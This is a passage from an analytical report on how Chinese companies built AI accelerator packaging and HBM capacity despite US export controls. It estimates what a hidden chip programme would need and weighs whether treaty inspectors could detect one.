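Chinese companies got past the controls with tools they had already installed, unrestricted types of tools, Chinese-made tools, and finished memory from abroad. A single Ascend processor could depend on all four, so their contributions overlap.

Most of China's 2.5D output up to 2025 probably came from lines equipped before BIS restricted etchers for through-silicon vias by type. SJ Semiconductor earned 2.08 billion yuan from multi-chip packages in 2024, and the type restriction took effect only that December. The company's Entity List status did not take away the tools it already owned. JCET also built its 2.5D business on older bumping and fan-out lines, though that business still seemed small in 2025. CXMT may have equipped its first HBM line before the restriction too, but the line has produced very little so far.

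Chip factories did the same with lithography. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign machines to their limits. AEI, a Washington think tank, proposes restricting the servicing of lithography machines already in China. A servicing ban would also affect packaging lines, but only if the countries that supply most of the grinders and bonders joined it.

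Almost every Chinese package must have passed through tools of an unrestricted type, which include flip-chip bonders, grinders and molding presses. That makes this the broadest of the four ways, though nobody can say how much output depended on it alone. The sales were often legal and left ordinary commercial records, but those records are hard to interpret because JCET needs a new grinder for phone chips as much as for accelerators.

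Lithography tools show how a restriction on particular buyers can fail. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies were buying large numbers of advanced lithography machines that the rules barred only certain companies from buying. ASML sold most of its immersion systems, its best tools short of extreme ultraviolet (EUV), to China in 2024. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, while the other could import tools for older chips. A record of which building received a machine would not show which factory's wafers the machine processed.

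Chinese polishers and copper platers are established products, but no published figures show how many accelerators or how much HBM has been made with Chinese machines. SJ Semiconductor had Chinese grinding and dicing tools in trial production in mid-2026. YMTC uses wafer bonding to make flash memory in volume, and Chinese bonders for that process are now on sale. The measurable contribution of Chinese tools to AI hardware is therefore small. They matter more for the future, because a Chinese factory that buys a Chinese bonder creates no export record.

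Finished memory from abroad supported by far the most accelerator output. China's stock of 13 million stacks was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis. Estimates of Huawei's total output of 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of 2025 range from about 0.9 to 1.3 million chips, and probably nearly all of those chips used foreign memory. Watching bonders in China would not have revealed this memory, because SK hynix and Samsung had already stacked it.

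Monitoring HBM makers would have worked much better. Inspectors at Samsung's factories would almost certainly have noticed the 7 million stacks, worth over $1 billion according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, that the company reportedly shipped to China just before the deadline. This favours the part of Scher and colleagues' draft that tracks memory from fabrication over the part about packaging tools.

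Once in China, the stacks would be easy to hide. A stack with an area of 96 mm² and a height of 0.72 mm has a volume of about 69 mm³, so 13 million of them would take up 0.9 cubic metres without their trays. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests requiring storage sites to keep AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that inspectors have something to check. The same rule could apply to memory stacks, but only at declared warehouses.

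### The case that tool records miss much of the capacity

The strongest evidence for this view is that a packaging company can start 2.5D packaging without buying unusual equipment. JCET's organic interposers mostly need the types of tools that a bumping line already has. The mass reflow method for solder-bonded HBM uses ovens and presses common across the packaging industry. Only the via etchers are more specialized, and ordinary interposer lines and DRAM factories use those too.

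Machine counts also reveal little about output. If CXMT raised its stack yield from 25% to 70%, the level reported for SK hynix, it would get 2.8 times as many working stacks from the same wafers and machines. An inspector with a perfect list of CXMT's equipment would see no change, and would need production records or a count of finished stacks to detect the increase.

Even a well-known machine can be hard to locate. ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives he was concerned that one had reached the country. ASML denied it. Bonders would be much harder to track in a register, because they come from companies in several countries and many of them move through ordinary trade.

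How much this matters depends on the size of the programme that inspectors need to catch. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips. The next table estimates what a hidden programme would need to match the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s with Huawei's 910C. Matching their peak speed would take about 12,400 of Huawei's chips. The calculation assumes CSIS's yields of 20% for processor dies and 75% for packages, a yield of 25% for HBM stacks, and two interposers for each 910C.

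| Input | Wafers needed | Estimated yearly capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2,070 | 540,000 (SMIC, all advanced chips) | 0.4% |
| Interposers | 1,070 | 192,000 (SJ Semiconductor's main expansion, when complete) | 0.6% |
| DRAM dies for HBM | 7,050 | 360,000 (CXMT's HBM wafers at the rate forecast for the end of 2026) | 2.0% |

The equipment for this would be easy to overlook. At 7 µm a minute, one etching chamber could etch the vias in all those DRAM and interposer wafers in about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks. Building the 530,000 attempted stacks would take 4.2 million die placements, or about three months for one bonder placing 2,000 dies an hour, the rate of a fast hybrid bonder. Real machines stop for loading and maintenance, but even at a quarter of these speeds, a handful could finish the work in a year.

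A programme ten times larger would take a fifth of the HBM wafers forecast in the table, and CXMT's actual HBM output in 2026 was far below that rate. Someone would have to explain to customers and managers where the memory had gone.

### The case that output is small and visible

The opposite view is that inspectors would have only a few sites to visit, because a hidden packaging line is useless without processor and DRAM dies, which come from large factories that few companies can build. CXMT has three DRAM factories at publicly known locations, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month. Fujian Jinhua, the other Chinese company making DRAM in large quantities, has a process that may be too old for HBM.

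By market figures, Koopmanschap and Barten's claim about concentration still held in 2026, six years after the controls on Huawei tightened. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures quoted by Reuters. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding and leave essentially nothing for CXMT. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

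Outsiders could tell that China's total was small next to Nvidia's, but could not have noticed a diversion of a few percent. Outside estimates of Huawei's chips up to the end of 2025 imply between 6.1 and 7.9 million HBM stacks in working products. The 1.8 million difference would be enough for 225,000 910Cs, about 18 times as many as the hidden programme in the table. Forecasts of CXMT's 2026 output were also far too high.

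An agreement could also require monitoring of small numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues would require it for any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power or memory, and eleven 910Cs would exceed the memory limit. One wafer could supply enough interposers for 15 910Cs before losses, or about 11 at the packaging yield given by CSIS.

A cluster that small could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, so inspectors could tolerate some leakage. For larger programmes, the data centre may be easier to find than the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10 megawatts or more, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. Huawei's largest systems use more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so an Ascend data centre would be easier to spot. However, looking for data centres would miss chips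 that have not been installed.

Both views can be right because they concern different quantities. Scarce memory and low yields have kept China's total output small enough for outsiders to estimate roughly. They still could not tell the tools for a modest hidden programme from those that serve the ordinary industry. Higher yields would weaken the case that outsiders can see China's output, since the same DRAM factories would then supply more HBM from a smaller share of their wafers.

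### Disclosure without inspection

Much of the evidence about Chinese packaging comes from what companies disclosed to raise money from investors. To list its shares in Shanghai, SJ Semiconductor published the maximum size of its interposers, the budget of each research project and the share of sales going to its largest customer. A hidden packaging line would not be described in a prospectus, and its managers would not announce the start of volume production.

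Company disclosures suggest what a secret programme would leave out. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, and Tongfu's filings don't mention the HBM2 samples it reportedly made. Huawei, which is unlisted, has never named the maker of its memory.

The Chinese record, though, did not test inspections. Export controls determine whether a supplier may ship something. Once a machine has arrived, its supplier may service it, but no outside body counts the wafers that pass through it. The companies had no duty to declare their production lines to anyone abroad, and the threat of sanctions gave them good reason to keep quiet. Inspectors under an agreement could enter the factories, compare wafers received with packages shipped, and interview engineers. They would probably have discovered SJ Semiconductor's 2023 growth on their first visit.

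American rules come closest to inspection in how they treat packaging companies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the 2025 rule aims partly to oversee chip designers and packagers directly, and they must supply attestations before an export. But BIS does not approve packagers based in China, so the rule produces reports on foreign chips and almost none on China's domestic ones.

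BIS's exception for slower HBM includes a count, but only of memory that entered China under it. Its 1% tolerance would also be too loose for a treaty, because 130,000 of the 13 million stacks China had stockpiled could go missing, almost exactly the number the hidden programme in the table would need.
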